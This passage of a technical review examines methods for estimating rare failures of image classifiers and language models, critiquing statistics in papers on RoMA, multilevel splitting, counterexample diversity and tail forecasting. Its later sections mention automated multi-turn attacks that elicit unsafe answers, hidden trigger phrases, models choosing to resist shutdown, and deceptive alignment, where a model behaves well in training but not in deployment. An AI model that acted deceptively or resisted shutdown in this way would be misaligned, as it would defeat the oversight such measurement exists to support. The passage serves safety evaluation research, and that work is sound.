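The gRoMA experiment used 100 images per class and a DenseNet with about 800,000 parameters and 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It took less than 21 minutes per class. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. All the airplane images showed the Airbus A320-200, so that score covers a narrower range of images than the others.

The meaning of the scores is also unclear. In gRoMA's formal definition, a violation is a change of 0.07 or more in the confidence in the image's class. But the scores come from RoMA, which measures the confidence in wrong classes.

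gRoMA allows an error of five percentage points and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance of exceeding it. The reported chance was below 0.16% for ships and below 0.0005% for five other classes, including airplanes. However, Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that the local scores can never exceed. gRoMA sets them at five standard deviations on either side of the mean, calculated from the sample, and justifies this by assuming a normal distribution. Local scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and with those limits, 100 images provide no guarantee for a tolerance of five points. Even allowing a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance, it would have to be 16 points.

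Suppose that 6% of the images in a class fail under every perturbation. A sample of 100 has a 0.2% chance of missing all of them, which is 400 times the 0.0005% limit. The score would then be close to 100% even though the true value would be at most 94%, and the sample's standard deviation would not reveal the error. A tolerance of five points is also too wide to establish that airplanes are more robust than cats, because their scores differ by only 0.39 points.

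The fitted tails add little to the average, because fragile images contribute most of it. Using more images would improve the average more than estimating tiny probabilities more accurately around the same 100 images.

The main check of RoMA against exact results has a similar limitation. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, which divides the input space into safe and unsafe regions and measures their volumes. RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact results on the six small networks for which Exact Count finished within 24 hours. But these networks failed on 10.6% to 95.4% of inputs, so 10,000 plain samples would have been about as accurate. The comparison does not test RoMA's estimates for failure rates of one in a million or lower.

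### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

A tester may also want common inputs to count for more than rare ones. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) divides the input space into small cells. If w_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i and p_i is the failure probability there, the overall failure probability is

$$P=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

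The method estimates the weights from collected data and the local probabilities by plain Monte Carlo or splitting. It then combines the uncertainty in both, assuming all the estimates are independent, to calculate an upper limit for P. A test problem with two input variables needed 250 × 250 cells. Many cells contain no data, so the method assigns them the label the network predicts most often there. A network that is wrong throughout such a cell would appear right.

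Dividing the space of images into cells would take far too many cells, so the method evaluates a random selection of neighbourhoods around the collected images and weights each by its estimated density. If the collected images already follow the input distribution, as the method assumes, common inputs are sampled more often and then also weighted more heavily, so their frequency is counted twice. Suppose there are two kinds of image, and one is nine times as common and nine times as dense as the other. It makes up 90% of a random sample but gets about 99% of the weight. If the rarer kind is more fragile, the method will underestimate the overall failure probability.

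### Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes RoMA and gRoMA as tools for regulators. An authority would set an acceptable failure rate, and the developer would have to show that the system stays below it. The paper's example is a car's emergency braking system, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour taken from aviation. It describes how the certification would work but reports no measurements on a braking network.

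If the scores are not normal, they offer two alternatives. The developer can either narrow or redefine the set of perturbations until the scores pass the test, and then must state which conditions the certificate leaves out, or count failures exhaustively, which is impractical for large networks. Under the first option, what the certificate covers depends on whether the scores are normal, and the excluded conditions may be the dangerous ones.

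Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and falsely certify an unsafe system. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance. By that calculation, an error of at most 10⁻⁹ with δ = 0.01 requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ nominal inputs, but the gRoMA experiment used 100 per class.

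## Are the counterexamples real, and do they differ?

A tester who wants to repair a network needs counterexamples, not just an estimate of how common they are. Li and colleagues present ACE as a way to find "rare and diversified" counterexamples for adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs it got wrong.

Counterexamples can differ across nominal inputs or within one neighbourhood. Almost any search method will give the first kind of diversity if it is run on many nominal inputs, but the second kind depends on the method. Suppose random perturbations sometimes make the network misclassify a handwritten 4, and that it reads 90% of these failures as 9 and 10% as 1. An attack typically follows the gradient to one strong counterexample, most likely a 9. Splitting is meant to return a sample of all the failures. Webb and colleagues point out that its final samples follow the distribution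 of random perturbations, restricted to those that cause a failure, so the network should read about 20 of 200 samples as 1.

Sampling failures in proportion to their probability does not maximize their variety. A type that makes up one in 10,000 failures has only a 2% chance of appearing among 200 samples, whereas an attack aimed at that wrong class might find it at once.

### How copying reduces variety

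At every level, splitting discards most of its samples and replaces them with copies of the survivors. Suppose an idealised run uses 200 samples and keeps a tenth of them at each of 15 levels, which corresponds to a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and that a sample's chance of surviving does not depend on its ancestry. Li and colleagues also used 200 samples and kept a tenth at each level.

Each sample is a copy of one of 20 survivors, so two samples have the same parent with probability 1/20. Over 15 levels, the chance that two samples descend from the same original sample is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The final 200 samples trace back to nearly all of the last 20 survivors, about 13 of the 20 before them, and about 10 of the 20 before those. On average, they descend from only about three of the original 200 samples.

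With 10,000 samples, as in many of Webb and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 survive each level. Two final samples then have only a 1.5% chance of sharing an original ancestor, and the final set descends from about 120 of the original samples.

*Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018) proves that, under certain assumptions, the family trees of such copy-and-discard algorithms approach Kingman's coalescent, a model from population genetics. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) derives the same limit from simpler conditions. In this model, all the final samples descend from one original sample after about 40 levels if 20 samples survive each level, or after about 2,000 levels if 1,000 survive.

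### What random moves can restore

Shared ancestry is not a problem if MCMC moves the copies far enough from their parents. With enough moves, the descendants of one sample can spread over the whole connected region above the current level.

Li and colleagues attempted 10 moves per level. If these succeeded at the target rate of 23.4%, each copy moved only two or three times before the next round of discarding, so the counterexamples may still resemble the few samples they were copied from.

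More moves do not help if the failures lie in separate regions. Suppose the margin drops to −2 between two failure regions. Copies can cross between them until the level rises above −2. After that, the algorithm rejects every move into the gap, and small moves cannot jump over it, so each family stays on its own side until the end of the run.

The table shows the chance that a run misses a separate failure region entirely, if the region holds the same share of the samples' probability at every level. It compares fully independent samples with families that never cross the gap.

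| Region's share of failures | 200 independent samples | 200 samples, no crossing | 10,000 samples, no crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically zero | 75% | practically zero |
| 1% | 13% | 97% | 30% |

A real network can be less favourable. Kinnear and DiazDelaO describe the "meatball" test function, in which a valley separates the centre of the input distribution from the most likely failures. Hardly any of the first samples lead towards those failures, so the later levels have nothing to preserve. They designed their niching search to avoid this problem.

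### What ACE's images show

Li and colleagues' evidence for diversity is a figure showing pairs of misclassified characters, grouped by radius and by the wrong class the network predicted. For each pair, they took the counterexamples with the lowest and highest local failure probability out of ten. A neighbourhood has only one local failure probability, so the two characters in a pair must come from different nominal inputs. The figure therefore illustrates diversity across nominal inputs, which the character generator supplies, but provides no evidence about diversity within a neighbourhood.

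The ACE paper reports no measure of diversity and no comparison with counterexamples from an attack. Only ACE's splitting runs produce counterexamples, although the paper says ACE can produce as many as one wishes. For each remaining input, the regression predicts a local failure probability without finding a failure. In the largest experiment, ACE ran splitting on 60 of 800 inputs. It estimated that roughly a quarter of inputs had a local failure probability above 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to about 16 of those 60.

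### How could diversity be measured?

A tester can check for lost diversity in several ways, each with a weakness:

| Measure | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Number of original samples with descendants in the final set | Ignores how far the copies have moved |
| Average distance between pairs of counterexamples | Irrelevant noise can dominate it |
| Number of clusters | Depends on how the tester defines a cluster |
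| Number of wrong classes reached | Different weaknesses can lead to the same wrong class |

Counting ancestors takes almost no extra computation, because the algorithm only has to copy a label along with each sample. Pairwise distance can be misleading for images. Two random perturbations of an MNIST image within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 are typically about 2.3 apart in the ℓ2 norm. If 20 pixels cause the failure and two counterexamples agree exactly on those pixels, the distance between them falls by only about 1%.

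To find clusters, a tester can apply the midpoint check from niching to pairs of counterexamples. If the midpoint is not a counterexample, the two may belong to separate clusters, but they may also lie at opposite ends of one curved region. The tester can also repeat the whole run. If counterexamples are much closer to others from the same run than to those from different runs, this suggests that each run has explored only part of the failures.

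### Does guided search find more kinds of failure?

Software testing researchers have measured diversity more directly. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, first ran each system on a dense grid of inputs to map where it fails. They then scored each search by the average distance from each failure on the grid to the nearest failure the search found, so a lower score means better coverage. For example, if the known failures are at positions 1, 2 and 9, a search that finds only a failure at 1.5 scores 2.8, while one that finds failures at 2 and 8 scores 0.7.

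Sorokin and colleagues searched for failures in a handwritten-digit classifier and an automated parking system using Pareto optimisation, which optimises for several goals at once and keeps each solution that no other solution beats on every goal. None of the algorithms they tested covered the failures better than random search. Adding diversity-promoting steps to one of them narrowed its gap to random search by 52.1% on average, but did not close it. Their explanation is that, with two goals, failures typically fill an area on a chart of the two scores, but the best trade-offs form only a curve, so a search that converges on the curve leaves most of the area unexplored.

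*TESTNAV* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a different task. It looks for combinations of image distortions that reduce a network's performance while keeping the input close to the original. In one setting where the best trade-offs between these two goals span a wide range, its Pareto search scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly a search finds those trade-offs, compared with 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for greedy search. The two results are compatible because *TESTNAV* measures how well a search finds the best trade-offs, while Sorokin and colleagues measure how well it covers all failures.

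Random search also needs failures to be common enough to find. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, present a method called BayesWarp that works as follows:

1. It finds the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer.
2. It picks the wrong class with the highest initial confidence as a target.
3. It changes only those parts, using a statistical model of earlier attempts to choose each change.
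4. When the budget for that class runs out, it returns to the original image and targets the next wrong class.

The table compares the number of wrong classes reached by BayesWarp, by random changes to the same parts of the image, and by AutoAttack:

| Network | Possible wrong classes | BayesWarp | Random changes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 9 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
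| ResNet50, ImageNet | 999 | 763 | 23 | 317 |

On CIFAR-10, random changes caused a failure for 5% of the starting images, compared with 100% for BayesWarp. The measure favours BayesWarp over AutoAttack because BayesWarp deliberately works through the wrong classes, while AutoAttack aims to find any successful perturbation. BayesWarp also limits the range of pixel values but not the distance from the original image, so its failures may not be close to that image.

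To measure variety, Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, count distinct pairs of correct and wrong classes. In their test on street signs, the network mistook an exclamation-mark sign for a crosswalk sign 390 times, which counts as one pair. Their tool samples points at a fixed distance from many nominal inputs. Finding more failures doesn't guarantee more variety. In two hours on ImageNet, the tool found 1,310 failures and 132 pairs for ResNet50, but fewer failures (909) and more pairs (194) for Inception-V3.

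Given the same time on ResNet50, the tool found more failures and more pairs than DeepRover, an attack that returns one failure per attempt. But the number of pairs combines diversity across nominal inputs with diversity within neighbourhoods, so a method that finds only one type of failure around each input can still score well if the inputs come from many classes. None of these studies measures the diversity of splitting's final samples.

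### Would a person call them errors?

A perturbation can change an image so much that the network's new answer is reasonable. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a counterexample a false positive. In one example, a verifier altered a handwritten 0 until the network read it as a 6, and the altered digit did look like a 6.

They collected counterexamples from αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, for three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks. Because people could not label thousands of images, they used a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label was acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, chose it. A counterexample counted as a false positive if the tested network's answer was acceptable.

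Afzal and colleagues report false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these figures match only the first network in each group. The counts for all the networks give 5.7% and 3.4%. For the first network in each group, they also checked the panel's decisions by hand:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples checked | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the panel | 48 | 12 |
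| Of these, actually genuine errors | 13 | 4 |
| False positives that the panel missed | 44 | 27 |
| False positives after the manual check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper gives the corrected MNIST rate as 12.86%, which matches neither these counts nor its own figure of 88.63% for genuine errors. The panel caught only 35 of the 79 false positives on MNIST and 8 of the 35 on CIFAR-10, so other classifiers are a poor substitute for human judgement. Networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

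Afzal and colleagues then required the verifier to find a counterexample whose label the panel had not accepted for the original image. For the first MNIST network, the false-positive rate fell to 3.2% after a manual check. The number of images with a genuine counterexample rose from 616 to 660, while the verifier proved only 13 more images robust. Most of the false positives had therefore come from images that also had a genuine counterexample nearby.

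False positives had little effect on the share of fragile inputs for this network. Of the 993 images tested, 70% had a counterexample and at least 66% had a genuine one. False positives could have a much larger effect on a local failure probability. If ambiguous images make up 99% of the failures around a nominal input, removing them reduces its failure probability by a factor of 100, even though the input remains fragile.

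These rates may not apply to sampled failures, because a verifier and a random sampler find different counterexamples. Li and colleagues did not count false positives, but they expect their character generator to keep nominal inputs away from the true class boundaries, which should make false positives rarer.

A tester can also exclude ambiguous images without a panel. Downing and Bultan disregard any failure that lies within the chosen radius of two labelled inputs from different classes. In 20-minute tests at larger radii, this removed 1.8% to 3.6% of the reported failures on three networks. The method only works when a labelled example of another class is close enough. Duan and colleagues instead used a separate image model to compare each failure with its original. By their measure, 71.3% of BayesWarp's failures were highly similar to the original image, compared with 32.4% to 57.7% for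 three other testing tools. But a highly similar image can still have a different correct label, since a few strokes can turn a 4 into a 9.

### Does retraining on the failures help?

Webb and colleagues suggest that the counterexamples found by splitting could "in theory" help to train more robust networks. Li and colleagues recommend ACE's counterexamples for the same purpose, but neither group tested the idea.

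Duan and colleagues did retrain networks on BayesWarp's failures. They selected 1,000 failures for each network, spread as evenly as possible over starting images and wrong classes, and trained the network on them for ten passes. For comparison, they retrained the same networks on images from AutoAttack. The table shows the change in accuracy on ordinary test images, in percentage points:

| Network | Retrained on BayesWarp failures | Retrained on AutoAttack images |
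|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | +0.44 | −2.03 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | +0.41 | −2.27 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | +0.74 | −1.64 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is 41 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. Duan and colleagues attribute the gains to the variety of the failures and their similarity to real images. But they did not test a network given the same amount of extra training on ordinary images, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

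It also measured accuracy on unperturbed images, not robustness. When Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, it became more robust but less accurate. The same may have happened to the networks that Duan and colleagues retrained on AutoAttack images.

False positives could make retraining harmful. If a perturbed 4 now looks like a 9, training the network to label it a 4 trains it to make a mistake. Retraining on 200 counterexamples descended from the same three ancestors may also improve the network little more than retraining on three would.

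A researcher could test the proposed use of splitting by retraining identical copies of a network, one on failures found by splitting, one on failures found by an attack and one on randomly perturbed images. The comparison would need nominal inputs that none of the copies saw in training.

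## Can rare failures of language models be estimated in the same way?

Sampling, splitting and importance sampling can also be used on language models, but the tester must first define what to estimate. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token cannot shift by 0.01 as a pixel can, so small random moves do not work directly. There is also no natural radius, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

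Most language models also choose each output token at random, according to probabilities that the network computes. The same prompt can therefore produce a thousand harmless answers and then a harmful one. If p(x) is the probability that the answer to prompt x is a failure, and D is the distribution of prompts, the overall failure rate is

$$P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[p(x)\big]$$

This has the same form as the average R_avg, except that the inner randomness comes from the model instead of a perturbation. At a billion prompts a day, a failure rate of one in ten million means about 100 failures a day.

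Testers also have to identify which answers are failures, usually with another language model. Suppose the judging model wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, and the true failure rate is one in a million. About 99% of the flagged answers are then false alarms, and even a perfect sampling method will overestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 100.

### Rare single tokens

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) starts with a problem where no judge is needed to recognize a failure. The model always outputs its highest-scoring token, and it fails when that token is a particular one chosen in advance. The prompts come from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or English words in random order, which draw each token independently.

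The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. For each model and prompt distribution, the reference probabilities came from 4.3 billion random prompts, and the targets were up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could make about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain Monte Carlo to measure such probabilities. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, because a model outputs a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

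Two of the four estimators use importance sampling, and two extrapolate from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally:

- Independent-token importance sampling uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score, and makes them more frequent at each position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling walks through the space of prompts by replacing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together.
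- Quadratic logit decomposition splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.
- Gaussian logit difference fits a normal distribution to the target token's lead over the other tokens, much as ACE does with margins for its first guess.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss:

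$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1$$

An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, while one ten times too high costs only 1.4. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
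| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Wu and Hilton think the Metropolis–Hastings version overtook the other version on larger models because interactions between tokens matter more there. The normal approximation was barely better than a constant estimate. Even the best four-layer result is modest, since its loss of 1.48 is the same as for estimates that are all about 4 times too low or all about 11 times too high.

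Importance sampling has to find prompts that produce the failure, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. No feasible search would find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. This is why they remain interested in activation-based methods. Their method assumes that the two parts of the activations are independent, which is only approximately true. With many more samples, its accuracy levelled off and stayed below that of importance sampling.

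The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester would not have those probabilities. They repeated the benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero and found that the importance-sampling estimates for the rarest tokens often collapsed to zero.

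Their own method applies multilevel splitting to the activations just before the last layer. These are continuous, so the sampler can again make small moves, and the target token's lead over the others serves as the margin. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. A tester who wants to avoid underestimating the chance of failure might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition, even though it is less accurate.

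Splitting in activation space also needs a formula for how likely each activation is. Parulekar and Liu fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to each coordinate separately. Some of their estimates were still far too low, especially for hexadecimal prompts. They traced these errors to a poor fit in the tails, not to too few moves.

### Whole answers to a fixed prompt

Testers are usually more concerned about harmful answers than about single tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any special attack. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

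| Model | One answer, always the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Small mismatches between the two models multiply across the tokens of a long answer, as they do across the pixels of an image. To limit this, they blend the altered model with the original, or return to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from plain Monte Carlo but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

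This comparison leaves out requests that produced no failure in 10,000 answers, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not from an altered copy. They repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards unfinished answers for which the model's internal states suggest that a failure is more likely. This resembles multilevel splitting, but it doesn't need separate moves to spread out the copied answers, because the model continues each one at random.

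### How much depends on the choice of prompts?

A model's failure probability can differ greatly between prompts with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to mislead the tested models. Rewording often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 for the most harmful of the 25 versions. Plain sampling supported the high estimates but could not check the very low ones, which may be too low if the altered model did not produce some kinds of harmful answer.

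The choice of D affects the overall failure rate just as strongly. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built a distribution that suits multilevel splitting. They draw 200 normally distributed numbers and convert them into 40 tokens, using the token vectors of a small language model. Small changes to these numbers then produce new prompts, though the prompts may not make sense. The method needs only the tested model's answers, so it works on commercial models.

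They studied two failures that a program can detect without a judge: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that consist almost entirely of repetition. The estimated probability of an overlong answer was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 3,700 calls, in which plain Monte Carlo would find only about one failure on average.

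Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of extreme repetition was 5.0% with one prompt generator and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the models fail in use. They compared the method with plain Monte Carlo in four cases and make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer failures.

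### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small sample

A developer may be able to test a thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the prompts with the highest failure probabilities:

1. Estimate p for each prompt in the sample, and convert it to a score s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
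2. Assume that the share of prompts with a score above s shrinks exponentially for high scores, so that its logarithm follows a straight line, b − cs.
3. Fit b and c to the ten highest scores.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is (b + ln n)/c, and convert it back to a probability.

The second step comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws approaches one of three standard distributions, whatever distribution the draws come from. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel distribution, the one with an exponential tail, by analogy with the scaling laws of language-model training, without proving that it applies.

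In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have failure probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Since −ln p shrinks by a third from the first group to the second, the forecast minimum failure probability is 0.2% for the top 0.01% of prompts and 1.7% for the top 0.001%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would expect the worst of 100,000 to cause a failure about once in 60 attempts.

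Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown. They forecast up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

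| Forecast | Top-ten method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Probability of a misaligned choice under the worst instructions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

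For the worst prompt in the first row, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The share within a factor of ten was 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

Most of the tests on dangerous information used the probability of one sentence or keyword, which can be computed without generating answers. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

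The top-ten method underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, so it overestimates more often than not. In a separate experiment, the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. This would happen if the logarithm of the tail probability curved downwards instead of following a straight line. Normally distributed scores have such a tail, although their maximum also approaches a Gumbel distribution. For these scores, a straight line through the top 1% and the top 0.1% would put the top 0.001% at 4.62 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.26. Only about one prompt in 500,000 would score above 4.62, whereas the line predicts one in 100,000. A line that works over two orders of magnitude may therefore be badly wrong over six, which is the range from a thousand prompts to a billion.

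### A mix of ordinary and adversarial users

*SCARCE*, which guides splitting with a learned score, includes an experiment on a population in which a fraction η of users attack the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automated method generated the attacks, revising its request over up to 20 turns. An answer counted as a failure if a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gave it a probability above 80% of being unsafe.

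The experiment measured how often attacks succeed and multiplied the result by η, instead of sampling this mixed population directly. With a success rate of 10% and one attacker per 1,000 users, the overall failure rate is 10⁻⁴. This assumes that ordinary users cause practically no failures. If one in 10,000 of their conversations also failed, the true rate would be twice as high.

The learned score comes from the classifier's internal states while it reads an answer. The best version measures each answer's position along the direction in which these states vary most. Splitting then estimates the probability of a high score, and a calibration step converts this into a failure rate:

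$$\Pr[\text{failure}] = \Pr[\text{high score}]\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that score high. If two answers in 10,000 score high, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, the estimated failure rate is 1.6 in 10,000.

The relative error averaged 2.6% over five attack turns and values of η from 0.1% to 10%, compared with 56.6% for the score that had worked well on MNIST images. But the reference values came from a limited number of recorded conversations, and their uncertainty intervals extended 27.9% to either side on average. Both the estimates and the reference could therefore be wrong by a quarter or more, even though they agree closely. If the same conversations were used for both the calibration and the reference, that overlap also explains some of the agreement.

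The failures were rare only because of the multiplication by η. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and plain Monte Carlo can measure a 10% success rate to within a tenth of its value using about 900 conversations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can find failures that are rare among the attacks.

The calibration also depended on the type of attack. Reusing it for a second type gave an error of about 42%, which fell to 2.9% after recalibration on labelled examples of the new attack. Testers can't recalibrate in this way for attacks that haven't been invented yet, because they have no examples to label.

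### What if the tail is different?

All these methods depend on the rarest failures resembling something in the sample, such as the highest-scoring prompts, the activations or the known attacks. Suppose a model always fails when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one prompt in a million contains it. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the ten highest scores come from other prompts, and the forecast is the same as if the phrase caused no failures. At a billion prompts a day, the phrase would cause about 1,000 failures a day.

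Importance sampling and splitting can also miss such a phrase, because nearby prompts may give no sign of it. Activation-based methods do not have to find the phrase, but a distribution fitted to ordinary activations may not reflect the activations that the phrase produces. Wu and Hilton discuss a particularly difficult case, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but not in deployment. They suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a small probability. This makes it possible in principle to sample the failure, but may also make the failure extremely rare.

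The extrapolation would also fail if the prompts changed. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case among unseen prompts with good accuracy, but they split their 7,725 reworded requests at random. Almost every original request therefore had rewordings in both parts, and the larger part was only slightly more than twice the size of the smaller one.

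Drawing too few answers per prompt can produce a misleading tail of estimated failure probabilities. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have a failure probability of 0.1% and the tester draws 100 answers to each. About 95 prompts will show at least one failure, and four or five will show two or more. The ten highest estimates will be 1% or 2%, ten to twenty times the true value, and a line fitted to them will reflect only sampling noise. Drawing fresh answers to the top ten prompts would reveal the error.

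Testers can check the assumption more directly by fitting the line to some topics and forecasting others, or by training a rare trigger into a copy of the model to see whether the method detects it. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast with real prompts during deployment. This shortens the extrapolation and tracks changes in how people use the model, but a failure with a separate cause may still first occur without warning.

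## What do exact proofs and attacks show that sampling cannot?

A failure that almost never happens by chance can still be a serious weakness if an attacker can find it. An attack algorithm can reveal such a weakness by finding a counterexample, and a formal proof can show that no counterexample exists.

### How can a very rare failure be easy to find?

An attacker who can compute a network's gradient might need only one step to find a failure region that random sampling would almost certainly miss. If the region has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, for example, drawing a billion random perturbations every second since the Big Bang would have given a tester about a 0.04% chance of hitting it.

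Consider an imaginary network with d inputs that all affect the margin equally strongly, some raising it and others lowering it. Changing an input by Δ changes the margin by wΔ or −wΔ. Under uniform noise within an ℓ∞ radius r, these effects mostly cancel out, and the margin has a standard deviation of wr√(d/3). An attacker moves every input by r in the direction that raises the margin, so the effects add up to wrd. Measured in standard deviations, the attacker gains

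$$\frac{wrd}{wr\sqrt{d/3}}=\sqrt{3d}$$

For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, this is 48.5 standard deviations. If the average margin is 11.4 standard deviations below zero, a random perturbation causes a failure with probability of roughly 10⁻³⁰. Yet the attacker finds a counterexample by moving each pixel less than a quarter of the permitted distance.

The gap widens with the number of inputs. For an ImageNet photograph with about 150,000 inputs, the attacker gains about 670 standard deviations. Even if a counterexample lies a tenth of the way to the edge of the neighbourhood, the local failure probability is below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. Splitting with the cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰⁹ that Webb and colleagues used would return zero.

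Real networks depend more on some inputs than on others, which narrows the gap, and their margins are not linear. The gap can still be very wide, as it was for Wang and colleagues' noise-trained network.

### Limits from above and below

A search for counterexamples and a proof can together bound the true share of robust images from above and below, as the Last Particle test and DeepPoly did on MNIST. Webb and colleagues did the same for the MNIST network they trained with Wong and Kolter's method, which also certifies robustness. The method encloses all the outputs a neighbourhood can produce in a larger convex shape and finds the highest margin within that shape. If this margin is negative, the neighbourhood contains no counterexamples. Otherwise the method leaves the image undecided, because the violation may lie in a part of the shape that the network's outputs never reach.

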